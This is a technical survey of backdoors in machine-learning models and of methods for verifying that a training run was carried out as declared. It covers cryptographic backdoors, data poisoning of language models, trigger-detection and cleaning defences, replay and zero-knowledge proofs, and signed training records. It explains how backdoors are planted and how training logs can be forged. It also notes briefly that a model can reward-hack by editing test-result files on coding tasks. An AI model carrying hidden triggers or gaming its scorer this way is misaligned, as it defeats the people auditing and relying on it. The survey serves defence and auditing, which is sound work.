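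Suppose an auditor receives one model and must decide whether the provider used the agreed training method or a dishonest version of it. Let h be a model from the honest method, h′ a model from the dishonest one, and A the auditor's test, which outputs 1 to mean "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible time, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]|

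is negligible. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of that form. An auditor who accuses 5% of honest models and 5% of backdoored ones has learned nothing, which is why only the difference counts.

The definition has a weaker form, black-box undetectability, and a stronger one, white-box undetectability, depending on the test's access to the model.

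### The 2022 theorems

The black-box theorem applies to any training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption. Without the key, no feasible search will find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Someone who sees the provider use the backdoor on several inputs still cannot work out how to use it on another. However, someone who reads the weights may be able to tell that the backdoor is there.

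For white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues proved theorems about two much narrower classes of model. Both are networks with a single hidden layer (a layer of units between the input and the output), and that layer's weights are drawn at random.

In the first class, *random Fourier features*, each hidden unit computes a cosine, and training adjusts only the weights from the hidden layer to the output. For this class, the theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding or estimating the shortest steps between its points. The other class uses *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For these networks, the theorem assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which roughly means that nobody can feasibly detect a faint pattern confined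 to a few of many measurements.

In the Fourier-features theorem, the dishonest provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers. Even if the provider hands over those numbers along with the data and the finished weights, no feasible test can distinguish the numbers from honestly generated ones unless it can also solve the lattice problems. This resembles Dual_EC, and the paper cites Young and Yung's work on kleptography as a forerunner.

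A customer who relies on proof of correct training instead of inspection could still receive a backdoored model if the proof covers the program and the data but not the source of the random numbers. The paper suggests three remedies: the customer could supply the random numbers, the provider could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could draw them jointly. Joint drawing is safe if at least one server is honest, as in Zcash's ceremony. All three remedies assume that the customer can fully specify the training method. The paper leaves open the harder case, in which the customer hires the provider for its expertise and cannot specify the method.

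### How far the theorems reach

Developers of ordinary neural networks also start from random weights, but they then adjust all the layers through long training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and do not show that a backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive such training. The definition also requires a known honest method for comparison. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a trained model's weights follow no known random distribution, so the 2022 white-box theorems don't apply to it. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that any model in use contains a backdoor, but they show that a clean inspection cannot always rule one out.

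In November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that is faster, for large enough problems, than earlier attacks on certain structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. The new algorithm does not undermine the 2022 theorem, which assumes only that problems on general lattices are hard.

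*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the Fourier-features case, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the person who holds it. The provider would then have hidden a weakness that anyone could exploit, as anyone could exploit Debian's keys.

Their own theorem gives the keyholder an exclusive power and covers deep networks, but under three conditions:

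- The first layer compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m, using random weights that training never changes.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the differences between their inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

The trainer again alters only the random numbers, here those for the first layer. The key lets its holder make a large change to any input and still get almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this kind also have pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but nobody can feasibly find them if lattice problems are hard. Dual_EC's trapdoor number likewise existed whether or not anybody knew it.

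Unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor here. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the auditor's accusation rates for models with and without the hidden defect differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100, this is √(100/1,000,000), or 1 percentage point. That difference is too large to count as negligible in cryptography, and the paper shows that a feasible test can detect a difference of about this size. An auditor could in principle combine such evidence from some 10,000 independently trained models, but someone who buys a single model cannot.

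Proofs about language models are weaker or less realistic. One line of work uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting programs so that, if two programs behave the same, nobody can feasibly tell which one a rewritten version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that this technique is far from practical and that even the honest models in that work must contain obfuscated programs. Another approach, from 2024, builds cryptography into a language model's weights, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that it does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

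### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

In the game, an attacker first chooses an input distribution and an ordinary function f that answers yes or no to each input. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with another function of the same class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. Finally, the defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, along with the function's full description, and must say which case it is.

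Choosing the trigger at random gives the defender a chance. If the attacker could choose it, there might be no way to tell which of the two functions had been altered.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends almost entirely on the *VC dimension* of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of answers. Consider rules that say yes to every number above some cutoff. Such a rule can give either answer to the number 5, but no cutoff gives yes to 5 and no to 8, so the VC dimension is 1. If the dimension is d, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

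1 − (a constant) × d × ε,

or one half if that is larger, since the defender can always guess. For a class with a dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, d × ε is 0.001, so the defender almost always wins.

The defender wins by learning to predict the correct answer on a given input. To do this, the defender runs the suspect function on a modest number of random inputs, which will probably include none of the altered ones, and uses the answers to make a prediction. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the function's actual answer differs from the vote.

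For some classes this method would take far too long. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists whenever a fast learning algorithm does. They also proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no fast defence for the class of all programs of moderate size. For some other classes, a defence can be faster than learning. With decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no checks, and inputs drawn uniformly, the defender only has to follow the given input through the tree once. An unusually long path suggests that someone added a special case for that input.

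The paper's main concern is models that behave well during training and badly afterwards, even though nobody planted a backdoor. The trigger in such a model isn't drawn at random, so the defences based on learning may not apply. But a developer could examine the training data and the rest of the training process, and the paper suggests that this might be enough to find the trigger even if the model is otherwise unreadable. Similarly, in the paper's own impossibility proof, a defender who knew the secret used to build the altered function could easily spot the trigger.

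### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that clean a model's answers whether or not it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing hands without checking for germs first.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers modulo 100 but be wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 27 + 58, the user picks a random number, say 40, and has the program compute 27 + 40 = 67, 58 − 40 = 18, and then 67 + 18 = 85. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result can make an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 27 + 58 itself wrong.

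The same approach works for models if the correct answers have a suitable structure. Suppose they are very nearly a linear function of n measurements, and inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To get the answer for an input, the user picks random points on a straight line through it, queries the suspect model at those points and extrapolates. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the region, so an attacker who corrupted only a few inputs has probably corrupted none of the points queried. The user repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries does not grow with n, whereas the number of labelled examples needed to learn the function from scratch grows at least in proportion to n.

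However, extrapolation magnifies errors. The method guarantees an answer within a given tolerance only if the suspect model's error is already at most 1/(20n) of that tolerance on most inputs, where n is the number of measurements. With 1,000 measurements, that is 1/20,000 of the tolerance. The paper gives a similar method for polynomials, where errors grow even faster.

Another method produces an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. It applies when the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits and the correct answers are close to a *Fourier-heavy* function. These functions include rules that depend on only a few of the bits and shallow decision trees. The new model may still make mistakes, but the attacker cannot choose where, because the new model is practically independent of which accurate model the attacker supplied.

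None of these methods requires access to the weights or trust in the provider. The user needs to know that the suspect model is accurate on average, which a modest number of labelled examples can establish. The security guarantee depends on the assumption about the correct answers, which an attacker cannot control. That assumption is strong, and good answers to open-ended questions put to a language model follow no such formula. The team describes its results as preliminary.

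An earlier defence, from the 2022 paper, averages a model's outputs over slightly altered copies of the input. It requires the correct answers to vary smoothly, and it works only if the backdoor changes an input by less than the defence does. An attacker who knows the size of the defence's alterations can defeat it by making larger changes.

### Backdoors that enter through labels

The 2022 theorems concern a trainer who controls the random numbers or edits the model directly. Most experiments on language models have instead used *data poisoning*, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with the unwanted response. In October 2026 Kaneko proved that data poisoning cannot give an attacker the kind of advantage that cryptography gives the holder of a secret key.

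The attacker has a rule V that marks each input as a trigger or not. The proof covers attacks in which V affects the model only through the labels of the training examples. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will later operate, and everything else about training must be independent of V.

The central lemma follows from looking at the attack as a learning procedure. The attacker feeds labelled examples into a training program and gets a model that gives the unwanted response when V marks an input and behaves normally otherwise. Anyone can therefore use the model as a classifier for V, by giving it an input and seeing whether the unwanted response appears. If the backdoor fails on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and goes off by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the classifier's error rate is

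ε₁ × (share of triggers) + ε₀ × (share of other inputs).

If half the inputs contain triggers, and a backdoor fails to activate on 5% of those and activates on 2% of the rest, then using its activation to identify triggers gives the wrong answer for 3.5% of inputs. A program that installs the backdoor has therefore also learned the rule that distinguishes triggers from other inputs.

If a feasible program can learn the rule V from examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same program and reconstruct V equally well. If no feasible program can learn V, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning. Keeping part of V secret makes no difference, because a defender who can see the inputs can see any secret they contain, and a secret stored in the weights must have got there through the labels.

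The proof doesn't cover attackers who manipulate the training randomness (as in the Fourier-features theorem), write the rule directly into the weights, use the secret to craft training inputs, or have the model call an outside service. Kaneko found that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method outside the proof, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems.

### Tests on four language models

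Kaneko tested the prediction on versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An attacker fine-tuned each model to produce a fixed phrase in response to triggers. A defender fine-tuned another copy of the original model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. The attacker and defender had the same number of labelled examples and the same training budget.

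In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule marked a list as a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A second rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, which the usual training methods fail to learn. A later experiment used three published attacks on text. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50%. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the others show averages.

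| Trigger rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical word pattern (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models still scored 82–87% on their training examples because they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for serious cryptography, so this part of the experiment shows the limits of ordinary fine-tuning, not of every feasible program.

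Another experiment used rules that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. The more strings a rule required, the more examples both sides needed to reach 5% error. The numbers they needed never differed by more than one step on the scale 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000.

### Where the defender gets examples

In most of these tests, the defender received correctly labelled triggers. An auditor of a finished model normally has none, and a rare trigger may never turn up in testing. Kaneko acknowledges that the proof does not address this problem and suggests that defenders could get examples from people who try to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident.

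In a more realistic version of the multiple-string experiment, an existing search tool, Piccolo, looked for likely triggers in the backdoored model. For rules with one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. Rules with three to eight strings required roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. Piccolo was also given the phrase the backdoor was meant to produce, which an auditor might not know.

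Reconstructing a rule also has limited use. Anyone who knows the unwanted response can already check whether a given input triggers it by running the model. A reconstructed rule could filter out triggers before they reach the model, but the proof does not show how to discover that a model has a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour. For a poisoned model, the best place to look may be the training data, if the developer has kept it, because it contains the attacker's own examples, though someone would still have to pick them out from the rest.

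## Proving that a training run was carried out as stated, 2021 to 2026

An auditor who searches training data for an attacker's examples needs to know that the developer used that data. Repeating the whole run and comparing the weights would show whether it did, but few auditors can pay for weeks of computing on thousands of chips. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a training run while repeating only a small part of it, or none.

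### Saved checkpoints and partial replay

Each training *step* adjusts the weights after one batch of examples. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the trainer periodically save the weights as *checkpoints* and log which examples were used between one checkpoint and the next. A verifier then picks some of these intervals, trains from the saved weights on the logged examples, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

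*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log. If θᵢ is a checkpoint, xᵢ the examples that follow it and g the training rule, then for every i

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε allows for small numerical differences between the verifier's machine and the trainer's.

Jia's team wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check training outsourced to strangers' computers. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a training history that leads to them, and the team calculated that working backwards through the steps takes at least as much computing as training. Later papers showed that cheats could still forge these logs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) attributes this to numerical noise.

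### Why identical runs differ

The noise comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Most developers train models on graphics processors, or GPUs, which split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. The order of addition depends on the computing units and memory of each type of GPU. Srivastava's team trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software and seed, and with settings meant to make results repeatable, but still got different models.

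They dealt with this by calculating with more digits than the model needs and rounding after each stage. This removes most differences, but not when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the trainer's chip gives 2.499 and the auditor's gives 2.501, rounding to whole numbers produces 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. But copying the direction would cause an error when the results are close to a whole number. If the trainer rounds 2.001 down to 2, an auditor with 1.999 who also rounds down gets 1. So the trainer logs a direction only when the result is more than a set distance from its rounded value.

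With this method, the team got exactly the same weights on all three GPU types when training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

### A referee between two trainers

Exact agreement makes it possible to settle a dispute with few comparisons. Srivastava's scheme is called *optimistic* because the client accepts the model unless somebody objects. An auditor who suspects the trainer repeats the run. Each side builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing its checkpoints, then hashing the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. If the two final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the two sides compare the hashes one level down and follow the first branch that differs, repeating this until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, that takes ten rounds.

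A judge then needs to repeat only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint to see who is right. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit. The auditor, however, still has to repeat the full run and needs the trainer's data, settings and random numbers. Refereed replication of this kind requires only one honest participant among several, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), but someone who took no part cannot verify the result alone.

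Both sides can also use the same type of chip and force the software to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. Training is much harder to make repeatable when a larger model is divided so that several GPUs share the calculations of a single layer. The GPUs must constantly add up their partial results, and the fast method for doing so does not always give the same answer for messages above 128 megabytes. The repeatable settings reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné's team proposes a custom program for this, but nobody has built it yet.

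Exact replay is therefore practical in 2026 for some training runs, including all of OPEN-1B, but not for every setup that large laboratories use.

### Checking the data without repeating any steps

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test that takes less compute. It relies on the fact that a model does unusually well, for a while, on examples it has just been trained on. A verifier can run the saved checkpoints on the declared data and check whether each one does best on the examples that supposedly came just before it.

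Srivastava and colleagues object that the test works only for supervised learning, in which every example comes with a correct answer, and that models may not always show the effect. A more serious weakness for an auditor looking for a backdoor is that a trainer can use all the declared data plus some undeclared data, and the declared examples will still leave the expected traces. Liu and Sharma (2026) compared methods in *Training Witnesses* and found that this one could not reliably detect added data.

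### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could cover every step of training and still keep the data private. In the usual form, described by Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, the trainer commits to a dataset and proves that the final model results from repeatedly applying the training algorithm to that data, starting from a random seed. The algorithm usually has to be public because the checker's program contains it (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025), although many companies treat theirs as a trade secret.

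For each training step, the trainer must prove that three calculations were done correctly: the *forward pass*, which gives the model's predictions; the *backward pass*, which works out how each weight contributed to the errors; and the weight update. These are mostly matrix multiplications, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. A technique called *sumcheck* lets a checker verify such a sum without adding it up.

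Suppose the trainer claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The trainer first adds up over y alone and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The checker sets x to 0 and 1, which gives 2 and 9, and confirms that these add up to 11. The checker then picks a random value for x, say 4, for which 2 + 7x is 30. The trainer sends f(4, y) = 9 + 12y. The checker sets y to 0 and 1, which gives 9 and 21, and confirms that these add up to 30. Finally, the checker picks a random value for y, say 5, for which 9 + 12y is 69, and confirms that f(4, 5) is 69.

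A trainer who claimed 12 would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a value drawn at random from an enormous range would almost certainly expose the lie by the end. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In a real proof, the trainer supplies the final value from the committed data, so the checker never sees the data. For operations that are not simple arithmetic, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

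Xia and colleagues explain that this is so slow because GPUs are fastest with 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate result. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fits on a single GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

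*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. For large language models, researchers have so far proved only a limited kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured proofs of single LoRA steps, each on one training example. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system that can combine its step proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

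*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer prove how well the finished model predicts a text, rather than prove the training steps. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The proof takes the same amount of work however long the training took. But it covers only the model's score, not how the trainer produced the model, so it resembles a black-box test more than a proof of training and can miss backdoors in the same way.

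| Source | What the trainer proves | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training step | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step | 3 billion | 122 seconds, plus 156 for commitments |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step | 13 billion | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
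| Liang and colleagues | Score on a text of 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The hardware, security levels and input lengths differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, and Liang's times cover the main operations rather than a complete proof. Checking a proof is quick in all the language-model systems. Liao's proofs take less than four seconds to check, but making one takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step. If both of Liao's times applied to each of 1,000 steps, proving a small fine-tuning run at 13 billion parameters would take about nine days.

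Peigné and colleagues also object that existing systems replace the GPU's rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Their design would prove the rounded arithmetic directly, but only for sampled steps. During training, the trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results, and an independent device would record traffic between the machines. An auditor would later choose steps for the trainer to prove.

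They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and that a working demonstration is about three years away. Their paper's title overstates the evidence, since they list 13 unsolved problems and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their network for each word. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a more cautious design, which mainly relies on repeating sampled calculations on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

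### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, also repeats sampled steps, but the trainer's own machine does so during the run. They developed it because reviewers of machine learning papers rarely have the computers to repeat the training a paper describes.

The record of a run begins with a fresh number issued for that run, a hash of the starting weights, and a hash of the *update function*, the program that carries out one training step. At each step, the recording software does the following:

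1. It records a hash of the batch of data and short fingerprints of the weights and of the optimiser's state, which is the information that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next.
2. The step runs, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. It computes a number from the record so far, which selects the step for replay with a probability of 1%.
4. If it selects the step, it restores the earlier weights, runs the declared update function again, and compares the results.
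5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one.

The trainer commits to each step's result before the software decides whether to replay that step, so a cheating trainer cannot choose to falsify only the steps that will go unchecked. The chain of hashes prevents anyone from removing or reordering steps later. Each signing key signs only one record, and the software derives the next key from it.

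Hashing billions of weights at every step would take too long, so the software multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the product, called a *sketch*. For example, a sketch might add one third of the first weight, two thirds of the second and two thirds of the third. Weights of 3, 3 and 0 then give 3, and changing the first weight to 6 gives 4. A real sketch combines the weights in many ways at once, and Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves it the same must affect many weights. During replay, the software also compares an individual weight chosen at random, which is more likely to reveal a widespread change.

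The software also hashes every short passage of the training text. Someone with a copy of a benchmark can use these hashes to check whether the trainer used its questions, even if the training data is secret. Only exact passages match, so a paraphrased question would not show up.

### The arithmetic of random replay

If the software replays each step with probability p, the chance that it misses all of k false steps is

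(1 − p)^k.

If the software replays each step with a probability p of 1%, it misses a single false step 99% of the time and misses all of 300 false steps about 5% of the time. These odds do not depend on the length of the run. In a run of a million steps, the software would probably catch at least one of 300 false steps, even though they make up only 0.03% of the total. To have a 99% chance of catching a single false step, it would have to replay 99% of all steps.

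Liu and Sharma tested this by secretly replacing, adding or removing training text. Their system detected the changes almost every time when the amount of text changed was what published poisoning attacks have needed, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. The changes were spread evenly over the run, so these results are less informative about tampering confined to a few steps. In another test, the researchers tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour without disturbing its sketch, but every change large enough to matter still showed up in the sketch.

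The tests covered models from 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. The largest was split between two GPUs, and the method made its training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. A single processor core can check the finished record. Large laboratories use thousands of GPUs, and nobody has published a test of the method at that scale.

### Who has to trust what

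The trainer's computer produces all this evidence, so the evidence is only reliable if the trainer cannot interfere with the recording software. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer controls the training program, data, memory and storage. They obfuscate the part that signs the records, scrambling its code so that the trainer supposedly cannot extract the keys or change what the code does. They call this an engineering assumption. They describe their protection against tampering with other running code as "best-effort".

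Their mathematical proof assumes something stronger than obfuscation, such as a zero-knowledge proof that the recording software ran correctly, but they chose obfuscation because it is faster. The figure of 1.19 therefore applies to a version with a weaker guarantee than the one they proved. A trainer who defeated the obfuscation could sign a false record, and the odds of replay would no longer matter. A trusted chip might protect the keys better, but it would require trusting the chip's manufacturer.

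The verifier must also know the exact starting state and count the attempts. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could abandon any run in which a replay exposed a false step and submit only one that happened to escape detection. Under Liu and Sharma's rules, an abandoned run counts as a failure.

### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scientists who do not know their final settings in advance. A scientist can experiment freely but must post a complete plan before starting the run that others will check. A second scientist trains a reference model under the same plan and compares statistics from the two runs, such as how strongly each step's weight changes point in a consistent direction. The second scientist also replays ten randomly chosen 50-step segments from committed checkpoints.

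The team trained small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The two checks together rejected every run in which the trainer had reversed some of the changes to the weights or corrupted some of the training data. But when the trainer had skipped 10% of the run and filled in the record, 31% to 47% of the fakes passed, depending on the type of network. With 30% skipped, 2% to 4% passed, and with half skipped, none did.

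Theory predicts roughly these results. If a share s of the segments is fake, the chance that k randomly chosen segments are all genuine is at most (1 − s)^k. When a tenth of the segments are fake, this limit is 35% for ten replayed segments and below 5% for 29. But if the trainer tampered with only one segment, the check would find it between 1.5% and 12% of the time.

The statistical comparison added very little, because it could hardly distinguish the faked records from honest ones. The replays alone did at least as well as the whole system. They take under 1.5 seconds, whereas verification as a whole takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. The reference run also sets the tolerance for the replays. For the image classifier, whose results did not repeat exactly on the GPU, the tolerance sometimes reached 84% of the distance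 the weights moved during a segment, which is loose enough that a partly faked segment could pass.

SciCheck also does not yet verify that the committed segments form one run ending with the submitted model. Liu and Sharma's chain of records does this for every step.

### What a valid proof establishes about data and code

All these methods compare a run with something the trainer declared. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, for instance, a trainer who substitutes an unapproved example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings has only a negligible probability of getting a proof accepted. If the approved data already contains poisoned examples, a model trained as declared will learn from them and the proof will still be valid. The proof will also be valid if the declared code for scoring a model's answers contains a mistake.

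An outsider may not even be able to look for such mistakes. The verifier in Liu and Sharma's system needs only a hash of the update function, so a certificate can confirm that the company used the same code throughout even if nobody outside the company has read it. A proof may also fix the seed without showing how the trainer chose it, so the trainer could still have used manipulated random numbers like those in Goldwasser's theorem.

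Reinforcement learning adds data from outside the computer, such as human ratings of a model's answers. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that, in an idealised model of cryptography, no zero-knowledge method can verify every computation that depends on outside answers. Such verification becomes possible if whoever supplies the answers signs each one. The signature would show where a rating came from, but not whether it was made carefully.

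A trainer can prove more specific claims about private data, such as that every document passed a stated filter, but such a claim is only as useful as the filter. Finding flaws that nobody thought to filter for requires someone to examine the data and code. The commitments let an investigator who gains access years later check that the files on the company's disks are the ones the run used.

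## Signed records and attested hardware for training, 2023 to 2026

An investigator working years later can check only what the developer recorded at the time. Several groups have proposed lists of what to record, and some companies already sign a small part of what those lists cover.

### Claims about training and release

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose six *training claims* that a developer would sign for each model:

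- the datasets, their versions and how the run sampled from them
- the training scripts and configuration files
- the software on the machines, including the version of each library
- the settings, such as the number of examples in a batch, and the random seeds
- the type of chip and the versions of its supporting software
- the start and end times, with hashes of the logs and the finished files

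Six *release claims* describe the file that customers download. They cover its name and hash, its format, any code packaged with the weights, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as internet access. The format matters because opening some kinds of model file can run a program hidden inside.

The developer signs the training claims with Sigstore, in the in-toto format, and attaches them to the model's hash, so nobody can pass them off as a description of a different model. When the model arrives, the customer's system checks the claims and admits the model, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to examine. The paper outlines how to test this system but reports no results. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning the files cannot fully detect subtle backdoors, which may require tests designed for the model's task.

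### Nine entries for a training record

The six training claims have no separate entry for the order of the training steps, changes to the weights after training, or the reward functions that score a model's answers in reinforcement learning. A record of the whole training pipeline would need at least nine entries, and different people or machines could sign each one.

| Part of the pipeline | What the record contains | Who signs | What a false entry could hide |
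|---|---|---|---|
| Data and filters | Hashes of the raw data, the filter program and the filtered data | The data's supplier and the team that filtered it | Undeclared or poisoned examples |
| Code and dependencies | Hashes of the training code and every library it uses | The author and a second reviewer | A faulty or altered program |
| Settings | The starting values and every change during the run | Whoever chose or changed them | A run that reviewers never approved |
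| Random seeds | Each seed and the method of choosing it | Everyone who contributed to it | Random numbers picked to suit the trainer |
| Reward functions | Hashes of the scoring code or model, and a log of its inputs | The author, a reviewer and any human raters | Rewards for the wrong behaviour |
| Order of steps | A chain of hashes linking each step to the one before | The machines that ran the training | Skipped, repeated or extra steps |
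| Hardware | The identity of each chip and the software it loaded | The chip, with a key from its manufacturer | Undeclared machines or software |
| Later edits to weights | Hashes before and after each edit, and the editing program | Whoever made the edit | Behaviour added after the tests |
| Released model | The hash of the file of weights | The developer | A different model from the one tested |

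The entries must also refer to one another by hash. Otherwise a developer could sign nine accurate statements about nine different runs.

An auditor who wants to check a data filter needs the text that went into it as well as the text that came out, so a hash of the final dataset isn't enough. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, recommend recording who carried out each cleaning and labelling step, and when. They point out that popular tracking tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases record dataset versions and settings but were not built to record cleaning steps. They tested their approach on a simple model that fits a straight line to data. Using the model's record, they repeated the calculation in a spreadsheet and got the same line. Nobody could repeat a language model's training in a spreadsheet,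 but the same kind of record would let an auditor rerun a filter on a sample of the data.

A second party needs to help choose the random seed, because an accurate record of the seed used would not reveal others that the developer had tried and rejected. The developer could commit to a long random number, receive another from the auditor, and use a hash of both numbers as the seed. The auditor would also have to count abandoned runs.

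Reward functions are harder to record than the rest of the code because their effect depends on the inputs they read. Suppose a company declares that it scores only its model's final answers. The scoring program may score any text it receives, and if a separate program also sends it the chain of thought, someone who reads only the scoring program will miss the mistake. Training will then favour reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence of how the model reached its answer. On coding tasks, the scorer may read test results from a file that the model can edit, which lets the model get a high score without solving the task. A useful record therefore includes the inputs the function actually received and a list of who or what could change them.

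Some reward functions are neural networks trained to imitate human ratings. Each of these *reward models* has its own data, code and seeds, so it needs its own training record. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists this among the organisers' open questions for a May 2026 meeting.

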